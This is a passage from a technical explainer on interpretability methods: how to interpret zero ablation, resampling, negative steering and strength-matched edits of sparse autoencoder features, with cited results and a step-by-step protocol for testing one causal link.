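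Like negative steering, zero ablation can create a state that never occurs naturally, as in the earlier example of a token with no language feature, so it isn't a neutral way to represent absence either. This is a reason to change the prompt itself so that the concept is absent, or to resample A from many such prompts and report the spread of answers. If these methods give Q as often as zero ablation does, the claim has good support. If zero ablation gives Q but resampling gives a mixture, the accurate claim is that the model stops favouring P and what it answers instead depends on what replaces A.

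Adding another concept supports a different claim. The earlier swap shows how the model behaves when California replaces Texas, but doesn't establish how it behaves with no state at all.

### A has no role

A null result is hard to interpret under any single baseline. Zero ablation may show no effect because a backup compensates for the loss of A. Mean ablation may barely change A's activation, and resampling doesn't change it at all if A has the same activation in the donor prompt. Negative steering can also show no effect if a backup keeps compensating, as in the earlier table.

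An experiment can also find no effect because the model or dictionary clips its values. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes such a case in a small test model. The code treated a learned feature as pointing the same way as the true one, but its weight on the true feature was −0.82. Steering "on" therefore pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU removed the change, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Steering the other way would have shown an effect. A result of exactly zero is a reason to check for clipping and look at raw scores as well as activations.

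Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects as an irrelevant component, so tests on the intact model alone cannot in general prove that a component is irrelevant. They instead measure how much each component's ablation effect increases after the main heads are removed. This measure ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best method using only the intact model scored 67%, and the best using only the model after removal scored 77%. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to about 40%, so the increase was specific to the heads that the backups replace.

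A null claim is more useful when it comes with a bound on the size of the effect. Suppose an experimenter zeroes A on 100 independent prompts and finds an average change of zero, with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2 logits, so the data rule out a large average effect but not one of 0.1. If the intervals are similarly narrow when the experimenter removes A together with likely backups, resamples it from varied prompts and reverses it, they can reasonably conclude that A has little role in that behaviour. If B changed while the output did not, that would still refute the broader claim that A has no role in later computation.

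### Matching the strength of two edits

Several of these verdicts require comparing edits of equal strength, which can be defined in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues compared the main options in the singular and plural swaps described earlier. Their reference edit used the encoder's own activations. The alternative kept the features the encoder had activated but recalculated their activations without allowing negative values.

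The researchers then rescaled the alternative edit to match the reference in either total length or *KL divergence*, which measures how far an edit moves the model's next-token probabilities. Both methods used one scaling factor per input. They compared how much each edit changed the logit difference between "is" and "are".

On the 304 Llama inputs, the average gap between the alternative and the reference was 0.181 logits after matching length and 0.021 after matching KL divergence. This fits the earlier result that matching length lost 11 of the reference's 175 successful switches, while matching KL divergence lost none. An experimenter who matched only length could wrongly conclude that the choice of activations had changed what the features do in those 11 cases.

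Matching KL divergence is somewhat circular, because the probabilities include the two verb forms that the experiment measures. When Zhang and colleagues excluded those two words from the matching, the average gap rose only to 0.029, but two switches were lost. In a test using "himself" and "herself", excluding the answers made the gap larger than with no rescaling at all. No method was best everywhere. On 24 inputs from the "himself" and "herself" test, matching the length separately at each token gave the smallest gap, 0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL divergence and 0.085 for total length.

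Using one strength for all inputs worked less well. In a harder test on Gemma-2-9B, the researchers built alternative edits to point away from the reference. A shared scaling factor, chosen on other sentences, reduced the average gap only from 0.876 to 0.704 and widened it on 216 of 346 inputs. By analogy, a steering factor that suits one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another. Zhang and colleagues also warn that agreement with the encoder's edit doesn't show that either edit captures the model's real mechanism.

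The strength-matching study didn't test negative steering, and its method has a limit there. For one feature, or a group scaled by one shared factor, zeroing (M = 0) and reversal (M = −1) change the activations in the same direction, so rescaling the M = −1 edit to the length of the zero-ablation edit turns it into zero ablation. Strength matching can compare an edit to A with one along a random direction, or reversal with a resample that points in a different direction. It can't show whether reversing A does anything beyond making a larger edit in the same direction. Testing that requires measuring the response at several values of M. If zeroing A lowers a score by 2 and M = −1 lowers it by about 4, the response is close to linear. If M = −1 lowers it by 9, something else has probably switched on or off.

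The steering experiments of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show how much matching edit strength can matter. Steering three Qwen features at +500 each put philosophical vocabulary into 88.9% of answers to practical requests, while steering one of them at +500 put it into none. But the three-feature edit vector was almost twice as long. Steering the single feature at +1000 distorted the state by a similar amount and put philosophical vocabulary into 55.6% of answers. The three features together still had a larger effect, but most of the apparent difference came from strength. Both strong edits also sharply reduced the variety of words, so the result concerns vocabulary more than the ability to write coherent philosophy.

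### Comparing dictionaries without choosing a strength

Ablation doesn't require tuning M, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses it to test whether a feature's effect depends on the dictionary in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each sampled feature, the paper finds the feature with the closest direction in a dictionary trained from another random seed. It then removes each feature separately and compares the changes in the model's output. A pair passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half as long as the change from removing the sampled feature.

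The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed with random decoder directions in the second dictionary or with shuffled matches. Ablation results can therefore carry over between dictionaries, but at layer 6 they usually didn't. Close agreement at the edited layer also didn't guarantee agreement at the output. One pair repeatedly passed a test at the edited layer and failed at the output on new images.

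If one dictionary has simply split another's feature into parts, combining several of those parts should reproduce the feature's effect. In the setting with the highest pass rate, a weighted combination raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560. Combining more features therefore doesn't always recover the effect found with another dictionary, at least in these vision models.

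Ablation has no adjustable strength, which prevents another error. Suppose two matched features have identical effects and the model responds linearly. Zeroing one and reversing the other would make the second change twice as long as the first. The difference between the two changes would then be as long as the first change, and the pair would fail. Reversing both would pass, but only if both responses stay linear. Ablation still depends on how each dictionary scales and divides its features, so two ablations may not be equivalent.

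### A protocol for one link

Consider a model that completes "The Italian word for cheese is" with "formaggio". A graph suggests that a supernode A, made of three features active on "Italian", excites a later feature B for producing Italian words, which in turn raises the score of "formaggio". The activations in A are 6, 3 and 2, and their decoder directions are perpendicular and of unit length. An experimenter could test the link as follows:

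1. **Fix the choices that could bias the result.** Decide which features belong to A, which layers to edit and what to measure before looking at any effects. End the edited range several layers before B, so that the model's own MLPs can respond. Measure B's raw score and the difference in logits between the first tokens of "formaggio" and its Spanish equivalent, "queso".
2. **Sweep M.** Try 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −2 and −5. Record later features that were inactive at the start, and check that the text remains coherent. Compare the effect at −1 with twice the effect at 0.
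3. **Zero the whole supernode.** Then repeat the test with near-duplicates of A included, along with any later components whose ablation effect grows once A is gone.
4. **Resample from a matched prompt.** Use "The Spanish word for cheese is". Suppose the three activations there are 0, 3 and 2, because two of the features respond to any language name. This edit removes only the part of A that is specific to Italian.
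5. **Inject random directions of equal size.** The zero-ablation edit has length √(6² + 3² + 2²) = 7, so random vectors should have length 7 for comparison with M = 0, 14 for M = −1 and 42 for M = −5. For the resample, the right length is 6. Use many vectors at the same token, including the directions of unrelated features, and repeat the comparison after matching KL divergence.
6. **Test the route through B.** Zero A while holding B at its original activation. Then leave A alone and set B to the value it had when A was zero.

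Fifty random directions would be a reasonable start. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used that many, and only 6 of the 2,400 resulting responses contained the meaningless codes that had appeared when they steered three features together. With five random directions, they could easily have missed the codes. The experimenter should also repeat the whole protocol with other words and languages, since one prompt can't support a general claim about translation.

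| Possible result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| B and the answer's score fall at M = 0 and fall further at −1, while random directions do little. Holding B fixed removes most of the effect on the answer | A supports the answer on these prompts, mostly through B |
| The answer's score falls at M = 0, but holding B fixed makes no difference | A supports the answer by another route |
| Zeroing A has little effect, but zeroing A with its near-duplicates or backups changes the answer | The behaviour needs the larger set, but not A alone |
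| Zeroing A changes the answer, but resampling it doesn't | The behaviour needs something that A supplies on both prompts, not the part specific to Italian |
| Only M = −5 changes the answer, even with near-duplicates and backups included, and random directions of length 42 don't | A's direction can influence the answer, but there is no evidence that the behaviour needs A |
| B rises at M = −1 but not at M = 0 | Reversing A can excite B, but there is no evidence that A normally suppresses it |
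| Random directions of equal size change B and the answer just as much | The effect may be a general disruption and isn't good evidence about A |
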